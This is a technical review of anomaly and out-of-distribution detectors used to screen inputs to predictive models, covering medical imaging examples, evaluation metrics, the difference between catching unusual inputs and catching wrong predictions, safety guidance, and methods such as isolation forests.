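# Anomaly Detectors in Front of Predictive Models: Costs, Missed Errors and Built-in Alternatives

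## What an anomaly detector in front of a predictor does

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from what is normal in a given setting. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories use it to find failing machines. It is also used to screen inputs to machine learning models. A trained model such as an image classifier returns an answer for every input of the right format, even when none of its possible answers could be right. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) note in *In or Out?* that deep neural networks are known to give such answers with high confidence. Many engineers therefore put an anomaly detector in front of the model to decide which inputs the system should act on.

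The *predictor* is the model whose output the system acts on. A *separate detector* is a second model that scores how abnormal each input is without using the predictor's internals. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise.

### One photograph through the system

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. It was the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to work without a clinician reading the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it in primary care offices, where existing staff worked the camera after four hours of training. The system uses four photographs per patient. An image quality algorithm checks their focus, colour balance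 and exposure, and whether they show the right area of the retina. A diagnostic algorithm gives a verdict only if the photographs pass this check.

If a photograph is unusable, for example because it is blurred, the system alerts the operator within seconds and indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. The operator then retakes it. If retakes keep failing, the system recommends drops that widen the pupil. In the trial, 64.7% of participants had usable photographs on the first set, and 23.6% needed the drops. Of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, 33 still ended with the output "insufficient image quality". The *acceptance rate*, the share of inputs that the system answers, was therefore 96.1%.

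All detectors follow the same general scheme. The detector computes an *anomaly score* s(x), which measures how abnormal the input x looks, and the system compares it with a *threshold* t that the engineer fixed in advance. The system returns the prediction if s(x) ≤ t; otherwise it rejects the input and uses a fallback.

When the detector rejects an image and the patient is still present, the obvious fallback is to take another. The system in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* rejected 1,487 of 5,176 first photographs of elderly patients, and 1,065 of the second attempts were adequate. With the retakes in place of the rejected images, sensitivity for mild retinopathy (the share of true cases found) rose from 78.5% to 87.6%. Other systems hand the input to a human or move to a safe default state. But *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors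 with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which deals with machines that steer by camera, criticises earlier work for assuming that a safe manoeuvre is always available when the vision system fails. Refusal has drawbacks in the clinic too, since 10 of the 33 patients whom IDx-DR could not assess had the disease.

Putting a detector in front of a predictor leads to two kinds of mistake. A *missed error* is an input that the detector passes and the predictor gets wrong. In the IDx-DR trial, the quality check passed 819 patients. The diagnostic algorithm overlooked 25 of the 198 who had the disease and flagged 65 of the 621 who did not, making 90 missed errors. A *false alarm* is an input that the detector refuses although the predictor would have been right. Nobody can count false alarms from the trial's results, because the 33 refused patients never received a diagnostic output to compare with the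 reference. A stricter detector tends to reduce missed errors but raise more false alarms. At the extreme, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out, a monitor that lets nothing through makes the system safe but useless.

### Kinds of abnormal input

Blur is only one way for an input to be abnormal, and a detector that catches blur may be no help with the others.

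A *novel class* is an input whose true label is not among the predictor's possible answers. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that sorts brain scans of tumour patients into glioblastoma and lower-grade glioma. A scan of a stroke patient or a healthy brain is a novel class for this classifier, because both available answers are wrong.

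*Covariate shift* is a change in how inputs look that leaves their correct labels unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, where the objects are familiar but performance can be expected to fall. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a surgical instrument classifier that was trained on clear video frames and is then shown frames full of smoke from coagulated tissue. The smoke doesn't change which instrument is in the frame. The effect of covariate shift on performance varies widely. In another example from *OpenMIBOOD*, a classifier trained on X-rays may cope with a low-contrast X-ray but is likely to do much worse on a CT scan, although the correct diagnosis is the same in both. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore classify a change as large as the one from X-ray to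 CT as *near-OOD*, their category for inputs that resemble the training data but still make the predictor unreliable. They use *far-OOD* for plainly unrelated material, such as a heart scan sent to a brain classifier.

Corrupted data come from a failure in capturing or preparing the input, such as a broken sensor, a blurred exposure or the wrong file format. Mild corruption is a covariate shift, but severe corruption is worse because it destroys the information that any prediction would need.

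The last kind is the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately altered to mislead the predictor. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) classes it as covariate shift, which is formally correct. In practice it behaves differently from smoke or night, because an attacker chooses the alteration and has good reason to choose one that looks normal.

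*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested a range of detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. For the X-rays and retinal photographs, many detectors dealt adequately with unrelated images and badly prepared ones. But no method did significantly better than guessing on chest X-rays showing a disease absent from the training data. A claim that a detector works therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of input the detector was tested on.

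### Reading AUROC and FPR@95

Papers on detectors mostly report two numbers. *AUROC* is the probability that a random anomaly scores as more abnormal than a random normal input, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *FPR@95* is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

An invented example shows how AUROC and FPR@95 can differ. Twenty ordinary chest X-rays have anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five X-rays of feet have scores of 10, 18, 25, 28 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair a foot with a chest. AUROC counts one point for each pair in which the foot scores higher and half a point for each tie. The three highest-scoring feet get 20 points each, the foot at 18 gets 17.5, and the foot at 10 gets 9.5. The total is 87 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.87. To accept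 95% of the chest X-rays, the engineer sets the threshold at 19. Two of the five feet fall below it and are also accepted, so FPR@95 is 40%.

So a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still, at a given threshold, let through a large part of what it is there to stop. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports results for ODIN, a well-known detection method, used with a classifier of small photographs of everyday objects. At a single threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3% of the images from one foreign collection and 50.9% of those from another, which showed house numbers, although its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90.

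Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers disagree about which class counts as positive, so "FPR@95" can mean two different quantities. Lotfi and colleagues, for instance, use it for the share of *normal* inputs refused when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example above, catching at least 95% of the five images of feet means catching all five, which takes a threshold of 9 and refuses eleven of the twenty chest X-rays. By this definition, the same detector has an FPR@95 of 55%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains both conventions. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

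Both numbers measure how well a score separates data that a researcher has labelled normal from data labelled abnormal. They don't involve the predictor's answers.

### Why engineers screen inputs

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) gives three reasons for screening inputs. The first is that a model behaves unpredictably on corrupted or irrelevant inputs, and a filter can reject them before they do harm.

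The second reason to use a detector is drift. Inputs change after training, and a detector can reveal that they no longer match the data the model learned from. Unlike filtering, this requires looking at many inputs together, because no single one need look strange. Engineers watch for a change in the scores over weeks or a rising share of refusals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines a detector for radiology images with statistical process control, a set of methods for detecting when a process departs from its usual behaviour.

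The third reason to use a detector is as a safety mechanism for rare cases. Training optimises a model for the average case, and its tested accuracy guarantees little on unusual inputs. This is the most ambitious of the three reasons and the least secure, because it depends on the unusual-looking inputs being the ones the predictor gets wrong.

### Three arrangements

A separate detector is one of three ways to get a warning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by what information passes between the part that predicts and the part that refuses to predict.

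A separate anomaly detector exchanges no information with the predictor, so it is easy to add to an existing predictor of any type. Hendrickx and colleagues consider this the simplest arrangement to implement. It also makes clear why the system rejected an input. However, they note that such a detector often cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. It can measure how closely an input resembles the training data, but it is of little use when the input is ordinary and the classes overlap.

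*On-model detection* uses the activations or outputs of the already trained predictor. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) sent an X-ray of a foot to a chest X-ray classifier, which returned "No finding". Its highest probability for any label was only 0.541, below the threshold of 0.768 taken from normal chest X-rays, and its internal representation of the image lay 71.65 units from the centre of the normal data, beyond the limit of 55.56. Either signal was enough to reject the image. A third signal, based on the spread of the probabilities, stayed within its limit and would not have rejected the image on its own. Hinkamp and colleagues propose another on-model method, RangeAD, which counts the neurons whose activations fall outside their usual range.

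*Abstention* means that the predictor itself withholds an answer. A simple rule can trigger it based on the predictor's confidence, using the same outputs as on-model detection. In trained abstention, the model learns to abstain as one of its possible outputs, so training shapes its predictions and abstentions together. Hendrickx and colleagues expect this to improve performance, but note that it requires detailed knowledge of the predictor and may require a new learning algorithm. The predictor must also be open to retraining, which Lotfi and colleagues point out is often impractical in hospitals, for instance where a regulator has approved one specific configuration of the model.

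Designers can choose where to put the detector only if it is separate from the predictor. In *serial* placement, the detector runs first, as in IDx-DR, and the predictor never processes a refused input. This saves computation when the predictor needs a lot of it, though at IDx-DR's acceptance rate it would save only about one predictor run in twenty-six. An accepted input has to wait for both models in turn.

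In *parallel* placement, the detector runs beside the predictor and a third component combines their results. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes such a design for a Renault plant, where a model classifies photographs of welds while a monitor checks the same photographs for blur and bad lighting. The waiting time is roughly that of the slower model, but both run on every input. Because the predictor also produces an answer for refused inputs, engineers can check later how many refusals were false alarms.

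### The case against a separate detector

Hinkamp and colleagues argue against the separate detector while proposing an alternative to it, so their argument is best treated as a set of claims to test.

One claim is that a separate anomaly detector adds computation, because every input must pass through a second model. Many of the most accurate detectors are reportedly too slow for uses such as checking user input in real time. On-model detection reuses computation the predictor already does. How much the added computation matters depends on the relative size of the two models, and a brightness check needs very little.

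An anomaly detector also adds a second system to maintain. Hinkamp and colleagues observe that teams commonly develop the detector and the predictor independently, even though both work on the same data. Each then has its own training run, settings and threshold, and the team has to check both again after changing a camera or retraining the predictor. Cao and colleagues also list the extra setup time as a drawback of auxiliary models, but they add that such a model can be the easier choice when the predictor does something other than classification, because many on-model methods are hard to adapt to other tasks.

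The most serious claim is that the inputs a detector treats as normal may not be the ones the predictor can handle. A detector fitted only to the training data has no information about which departures from that data the predictor tolerates. Even a narrow quality check can measure the wrong thing. The retinal camera in *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* scores each image by how much of the retina is clearly visible and prompts a retake if the score is below a fixed cut-off, but the score does not measure whether the image can be graded.

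The mismatch can be avoided, at least for simple faults. Engineers on the Renault project brightened and darkened test images, found the range outside which the weld classifier's performance dropped sharply, and set the detector's limits there. The detector was still a separate program and used nothing from inside the classifier. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, it caught between 90% and 100% of the seriously degraded ones, depending on the fault. Between 21% and 32% of its alarms were for images with little or no degradation.

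## Deciding whether to catch unusual inputs or wrong predictions

The Renault engineers set their detector's limits where the weld classifier began to fail. If they had set them where photographs stopped resembling the training set, the detector would have rejected different photographs. Before a team can build or evaluate a detector, it needs to know whether the detector should catch wrong predictions or unusual inputs.

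### Two targets and four kinds of input

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give both targets a formal definition. Let f(x) be the predictor's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The *model scope* M is the set of inputs on which the predictor is correct:

M = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal error detector accepts every input in M and rejects all others, a task Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. An ideal OOD detector does the same for D, the distribution the training data came from.

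The predictor f appears in the definition of M but not in that of D. So if a team replaces its classifier with another trained on the same data, the ideal OOD detector stays the same, but the ideal error detector changes because the new classifier makes different mistakes.

The table shows where the two ideals agree for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, frog and ship. Guérin and colleagues used this classifier for their illustrations.

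| Input | Example | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, predictor right | A cat at normal brightness, labelled "cat" | Accepts | Accepts |
| Usual, predictor wrong | A frog at normal brightness, given the wrong label | Accepts (missed error) | Refuses |
| Unusual, predictor right | A cat brightened fourfold, still labelled "cat" | Refuses (false alarm) | Accepts |
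| Unusual, predictor wrong | A dinosaur, which fits none of the ten classes | Refuses | Refuses |

The patients whose disease IDx-DR missed belong in the same row as the misread frog. The predictor is always wrong on inputs from novel classes, so none of them can be like the brightened cat, which it classified correctly. A perfect detector of novel classes therefore never flags a correct prediction, but it still lets through every error like the misread frog.

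A model can make errors on ordinary inputs because of how it was trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside what the car is meant to handle, and a rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. But a model that developers tune for the best overall score can also fail to learn one particular sign, even though a picture of that sign may look entirely normal beside the training images.

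### Where "out of distribution" begins

D is harder to apply than its definition suggests. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. At a factor of 2, the images have clearly changed but the classifier still gets about four out of five right, and the definition doesn't settle whether they are out of distribution. At a factor of 4, Guérin and colleagues wonder whether one picture of a dog should still count as a picture of a dog. If it shouldn't, the change is no longer a covariate shift.

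Geometry doesn't give a clear boundary between normal and unusual inputs either. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with data as complex as images, new samples almost never fall within the region that the training samples enclose. This is true even of ordinary test images, so only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution. By convention, researchers instead count the test images that came with the training set as normal and some other collection as OOD.

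One group tried to do better by asking two people to label which images in a large collection of photographs were OOD, and keeping only those on which both agreed. Guérin and colleagues object that what people find difficult is not necessarily what a neural network finds difficult. They consider it less ambiguous to call a set of images OOD if the predictor's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. But because this definition applies to sets, it can be used to detect a decline over time but not to decide whether to refuse the next image. It also makes OOD depend on the predictor again.

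Benchmarks differ in how they treat covariate-shifted inputs. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on a "full-spectrum" benchmark that counts them as in-distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) uses benchmarks that count them as out-of-distribution, on the grounds that some shifts make the classification task ill-posed even though the possible labels are the same. Rejecting a shifted image can therefore lower a detector's score on the first benchmark and raise it on the others.

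Safety engineers often start from a specification instead. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a cone of permitted positions and angles. Of 12,212 training images, only 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the cone, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. A detector fitted to the whole collection would have learned to treat approaches outside the specification as normal.

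Guérin and colleagues consider the model scope free of this ambiguity, which is largely true for a classifier with agreed labels. Other tasks need a decision about what counts as correct. For example, the runway model draws a box around the runway that never fits perfectly. Dario and colleagues accept the box if the area it shares with the true box is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together. Most applications use 0.5, which would give the same model a larger scope. But this choice is about how accurate the system has to be, which a team must decide anyway.

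### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a predictor's errors a perfect OOD detector would stop. They used predictors trained on three image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals and everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets, three with novel classes, three with covariate shifts (brightening, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial examples. Testing the resulting 27 sets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 cases. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts every ordinary one.

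On novel classes, even a perfect OOD detector had a median recall below 0.93, where recall is the share of the predictor's errors that the detector refuses. In most of these cases, it let through more than 7% of the errors, all of them ordinary test images that the predictor got wrong. Recall was lower for covariate shifts and adversarial examples. Precision, the share of refusals that were errors, is always 1 for novel classes, but it was considerably lower for the other two because the predictor was right about many of the altered images.

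The brightness test helps explain these results. Suppose a test mixes 1,000 original photographs with 1,000 photographs brightened by a factor of 2. At the accuracies above, the classifier gets 63 originals and 196 brightened photographs wrong. The perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened photographs, so it catches 196 of the 259 errors, a recall of 0.76. The other 804 rejections are false alarms. With a factor of 4, recall rises to 0.91 and false alarms fall to 379. The detector separates original from brightened photographs perfectly in both cases, and its results improve only because the classifier gets more of the brighter photographs wrong.

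The share of errors an OOD detector can stop also depends on the proportion of unusual inputs, which is probably far lower in a working system than in such a test. If one input in a hundred belonged to a novel class and the rest were ordinary photographs, the same classifier would misclassify about six ordinary photographs for each novel input. A perfect OOD detector would then stop only about 14% of the errors.

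Guérin and colleagues also compared six published on-model detectors on all 54 cases, using a statistical test to see whether one consistently beat another. The ranking depended on whether they counted errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations that training images produce and rejects anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall for errors but had no such lead for OOD inputs. ReAct, which clips the largest activations before another method computes a score, also showed its benefit most clearly on errors. A team that wants to catch errors could therefore easily choose the wrong detector if it relied on published OOD results.

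The comparison's weakness is that, for the five methods that need a threshold, the researchers used the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, which a team can't find without labelled examples of what it wants to catch. But later work also finds that a method suited to one target may not suit the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did less well at detecting wrong predictions.

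The target also affects how a team should fit a detector. One of Guérin and colleagues' classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. These images are in-distribution by any definition, so an OOD detector should learn to accept them, but an error detector should not. The researchers fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box with and without these images. Leaving them out raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but the team only has to run the predictor on data it already has.

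### Reasons to detect unusual inputs anyway

Guérin and colleagues conclude from these results that researchers should judge detectors by the prediction errors they catch. This is easy on a benchmark, where every image has a label. In a working system, there are also good reasons to look for unusual inputs.

One is that an OOD detector needs no examples of errors. A team can fit it to normal inputs alone, whereas learning to recognize errors requires inputs with known correct answers that the predictor got wrong. A good predictor gets few of its training inputs wrong, as the 127 images in 50,000 show, and the training data has no examples of a fault that has not yet happened.

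A perfect error detector is also at least as hard to build as a perfect predictor. Suppose a predictor chooses between two answers, and exactly one is correct for each input. A team with a perfect error detector could keep every answer the detector accepts, switch every answer it rejects, and never be wrong. OOD detection has its own difficulties, but it doesn't require solving the predictor's task.

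Unusual inputs are also an early sign of drift. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates more, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, and a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Such changes can show up in the inputs immediately, but nobody can count the resulting errors until the correct answers are known, which may take months. The predictions may still be correct in the meantime, in which case an ideal error detector would not flag the degraded mounting, even though a maintenance team would want to know about it.

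The remaining argument is that a right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. By definition, the ideal error detector accepts the cat that the classifier recognised at four times the normal brightness. But the classifier misclassified 62% of the photographs at that brightness, so a system that accepted them all would act mostly on wrong answers. Luck plays an even larger part when there are only two possible answers, because random guessing would get half of them right. Safety engineers have another reason to refuse such inputs, which is that no testing supports answers outside the ODD, even correct ones. As Hodge and colleagues point out, a developer's safety claims hold only within the ODD.

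This argument weakens as the predictor gets better at handling the change. At a brightness factor of 2, refusing every photograph discards four correct predictions for each error it prevents. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that in many applications, a predictor that copes with mild covariate shift is preferable to a detector that flags it. The two aims can conflict, since training a model to be uncertain about OOD examples often makes it less accurate under covariate shift. For mild shifts, a team should measure how well the predictor copes before refusing any inputs, as the Renault engineers did. The case for refusing unusual inputs outright is much stronger for novel classes, broken sensors and conditions outside the specification.

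A system can try to catch both unusual inputs and wrong predictions. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines the goal as accepting only correct predictions on known classes and rejecting both novel classes and shifted inputs that the predictor gets wrong. It also reports that covariate shift makes right and wrong predictions much harder to tell apart, at least for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. An error detector may therefore be least reliable when the predictor makes the most mistakes.

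Dario and colleagues divide the work between three detectors. The first uses the aircraft's position and angles to check that it is inside the permitted cone. It can't detect fog or a blurred lens, because neither changes the aircraft's position or angles. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied it is) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. The third uses the same kind of boxes as Outside-the-Box to look for signs of error inside the runway model, and is the only one that could catch a mistake on an ordinary image taken in permitted conditions. The division also makes an alarm easier to interpret. Dario and colleagues argue that when a detector reads the predictor's activations, nobody can be sure whether it has reacted to a strange input or to the predictor's error on a normal one.

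### Counting only the changes that matter

Lu and Ishwaran (2025) narrow the target further in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*. They work with tabular data, in which each column is a variable with its own meaning. They call an input *functionally OOD* when the relationship between the variables X and the outcome Y, written P(Y|X), differs from the one in the training data in regions that the model relies on. A change only in the distribution of the variables, P(X), does not count if it is confined to variables unrelated to the outcome.

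Suppose a model predicts survival after cancer surgery, and the stage of the tumour matters but the patient's height does not. A detector that weighs all columns equally might refuse an exceptionally tall patient's case as unusual, but the patient is in-distribution by Lu and Ishwaran's definition.

The method uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split cases by simple conditions such as "age over 60". It first identifies the important variables, meaning those that affect the outcome. For a new case, it collects the sets of conditions that the case meets, drops the condition on one important variable at a time, and notes which training cases satisfy the remaining conditions. Training cases that appear about equally often whichever variable is dropped resemble the new case on all the important variables. A training case that matches on only some of them appears more often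 when certain variables are dropped than when others are, and it ranks lower. The score measures how far the new case differs from the training data on the important variables.

Lu and Ishwaran report consistent improvements over existing methods, though on benchmarks they designed to isolate functional shifts. No such method can observe everything their definition covers, because the outcome is unknown when a new case arrives and a score can reflect only unusual values of the important variables. If a new drug improved survival among patients who looked the same as before, P(Y|X) would change but the inputs would not.

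In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues want an alarm only when a wrong prediction is dangerous. They study a self-driving car that forecasts the movements of nearby vehicles and plans its route accordingly. Suppose it predicts that another car will stay in its lane, but that car turns. The forecast is equally wrong whichever way the car turns, but they want an alarm only if it turns into the self-driving car's path. If it turns away, the road ahead is clearer than expected.

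Their detector uses the planner's cost function, which assigns higher numbers to less safe situations. The predictor generates many possible paths for each nearby vehicle, and the planner computes a cost for each, which gives a range of expected costs. The detector then computes the cost of what actually happens and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all the expected costs. This takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already done most of the computation.

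The researchers inspected 2,568 stretches of driving and labelled by hand those with a harmful forecasting error, which made up 3.5% of the total. The cost-based detector had an AUROC of 0.946 for telling these stretches from the rest, compared with 0.693 for a detector that reacts to any movement to which the predictor assigned a low probability. At the best threshold for each, the cost-based detector flagged 8.4% of harmless stretches and missed 7.9% of harmful ones, while the other detector flagged 45.9% and missed 24.5%. Two older tests that also monitor the planner's cost scored 0.932 and 0.912, so most of the improvement seems to come from monitoring that cost rather than from the particular statistical method.

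The approach suits driving better than medical diagnosis. It can raise an alarm only after the other vehicle has begun to do something unexpected, but that is still useful to a planner that keeps revising its route. A classifier that reads a single X-ray has no later observations to check its prediction against. The team also needs a cost function that captures what makes an error harmful, which is easier to obtain for driving than for most diagnoses.

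### What aviation and road-vehicle guidance asks for

Aviation guidance asks for checks on both inputs and outputs. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to build systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, whether outputs stay within specified performance limits, and whether confidence in those outputs is high enough. The systems should also record the results. The checks on outputs come closest to error detection, although confidence is only an estimate of correctness. EASA describes these objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance. Its newer texts, detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness from November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper from June 2026, are proposals (EASA, 2026). For road vehicles, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800. According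 to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components, which is closer to error detection than to OOD detection. ISO/PAS 8800 also addresses unusual inputs. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that it recommends deriving safety requirements partly from a definition of the input space and partly from weaknesses that emerge in operation, and *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) interprets it as calling for processes to manage unpredictable behaviour on OOD inputs. However, the safety consultancy exida (2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a technical report without requirements, which would leave the choice of target to the manufacturer.

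## Building a separate detector and knowing its weak points

Most separate detectors look for unusual inputs rather than wrong predictions, because a team can fit them to normal data alone. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose clean reference data, meaning inputs that the team is confident are normal.
2. Fit the detector to most of these inputs.
3. Score the remaining inputs, which the detector has not seen.
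4. Set the threshold so that the detector refuses a chosen share of these held-out inputs. To refuse 5% of 1,000, for example, sort the scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the 950th.
5. Test the detector on abnormal inputs that played no part in fitting it or setting the threshold.

The reference data need to be clean because a detector tends to accept anything that resembles them, including faults. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies in which detectors of one common type became unusable after training on data that contained anomalies.

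Removing inputs that the predictor gets wrong can also help. Guérin and colleagues raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77 across their 54 cases this way, a small but highly statistically significant gain. In their plots of one predictor's activations, misclassified images often lay far from the rest of their class, so including them stretched the boxes. However, Outside-the-Box uses the predictor's activations. An image that the predictor gets wrong may look normal to a separate detector, in which case removing it would change little.

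Scoring held-out data matters because a detector usually gives its own training data lower scores than new data of the same kind. In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann tried a threshold that accepted 90% of the training examples in each of six collections of time series. That threshold accepted between 23% and 86% of the ordinary test examples, depending on the collection. The lowest figure came from a collection with 30 training examples and the highest from one with 7,494.

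### Setting a threshold for unknown anomalies

A team can use held-out normal data to estimate how many normal inputs the detector will reject, but it needs examples of anomalies to estimate how many abnormal inputs the detector will accept. The examples it has may not resemble future anomalies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) give this as the reason outlier detectors traditionally learn without labelled outliers. They make an exception for anomalies that are well understood in origin and unlikely to change, such as some medical ones.

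Published studies often avoid this problem by using known anomalies to choose their thresholds. Kühne and colleagues describe several that did so, and the comparison by Guérin and colleagues did the same. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) compared ways of assembling the data used to choose a threshold, and found that monitors without prior knowledge of the threats did not match the performance of those with it. It concludes that earlier evaluations may not represent real use. Adding examples of expected threats, such as adversarial attacks, to the data could help, but only if a careful safety analysis has identified the right ones.

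A team can get a rough idea of how its detector handles unfamiliar anomalies by holding back whole kinds of anomaly for the final test. For instance, it might check the threshold on blurred and badly lit X-rays, then run the final test on X-rays of the wrong body part. A good result is evidence only about that kind of anomaly. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, it needs another kind of anomaly for the next test.

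### What makes an anomaly hard to find

*ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for anomaly detectors, distinguishes four types of anomaly in tabular data. Global anomalies lie far from all normal data. Local anomalies are unusual only compared with nearby points. Clustered anomalies form their own group, as when one faulty sensor produces many similar readings. Dependency anomalies break a relationship between variables. For example, snow and a temperature of 30 °C are each ordinary at some time of year, but not on the same day.

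*Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) estimates that about a quarter of the datasets it examined involved local anomalies and three quarters global ones. Different algorithms suited the two groups, so a team's choice of detector should depend partly on the type of anomaly it expects.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the others. To build one tree, the algorithm picks a random variable and a random value between that variable's minimum and maximum, then splits the data there. It repeats this within each part until every point is alone. A point's depth is the number of cuts needed to isolate it. The forest averages the depth over many trees, and a low average means a high anomaly score.

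*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the expected depth when there is one variable. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the formula gives a depth of about 1.4 for 10 and 3.4 for 3. Two thirds of the range lies between 4 and 10, so the first cut has a two-in-three chance of isolating the 10.

The method is worse at finding anomalies in the middle of the data. Suppose a forest is fitted to the clean values 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12 and 13. By the same formulas, a new input of 7 has an expected depth of about 3.2, while an ordinary 13 has a depth of about 2.8. The forest rates the 13 as more anomalous because isolating a value in the middle takes cuts on both sides. An input of 100 also gets 2.8, since every cut lies between 1 and 13 and the 100 always follows the same path as the 13. With many variables,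 an input that is extreme on several of them can still stand out.

Isolation forests can also miss dependency anomalies, because each cut uses only one variable. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) makes cuts at random angles, which involve several variables. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) argues that these cuts are still straight, so anomalies that only a curved boundary could separate remain hard to isolate.

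### Nearest-neighbour and one-class methods

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the reference data and scores a new input by its average distance to the k closest stored points. This works on the example above. With k = 1, the input of 7 scores 3 and the input of 100 scores 87, while an ordinary value scores 1 or less. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) describes nearest-neighbour methods as particularly effective for local anomalies.

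Their main weakness is the choice of k. If the reference data contain a group of similar anomalies and k is smaller than the group, each anomaly has close neighbours and looks normal. Zheng and colleagues show that if k is too large, the detector can miss a single anomaly at the edge of the data. In *The weird and the wonderful in our Solar System* (2024), a study of detectors for astronomical surveys, nearest neighbours gave the best results on artificial global anomalies. On clustered anomalies they did no better than random selection, and isolation forests did best. Clean reference data remove most of this problem, because the detector then compares new anomalies only with normal points.

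Distance between raw pixels is also a poor measure of how different two photographs are, because shifting a photograph slightly changes many pixel values without changing what it shows. Teams can instead compare features computed by a neural network. If that network is the predictor, the method becomes on-model detection.

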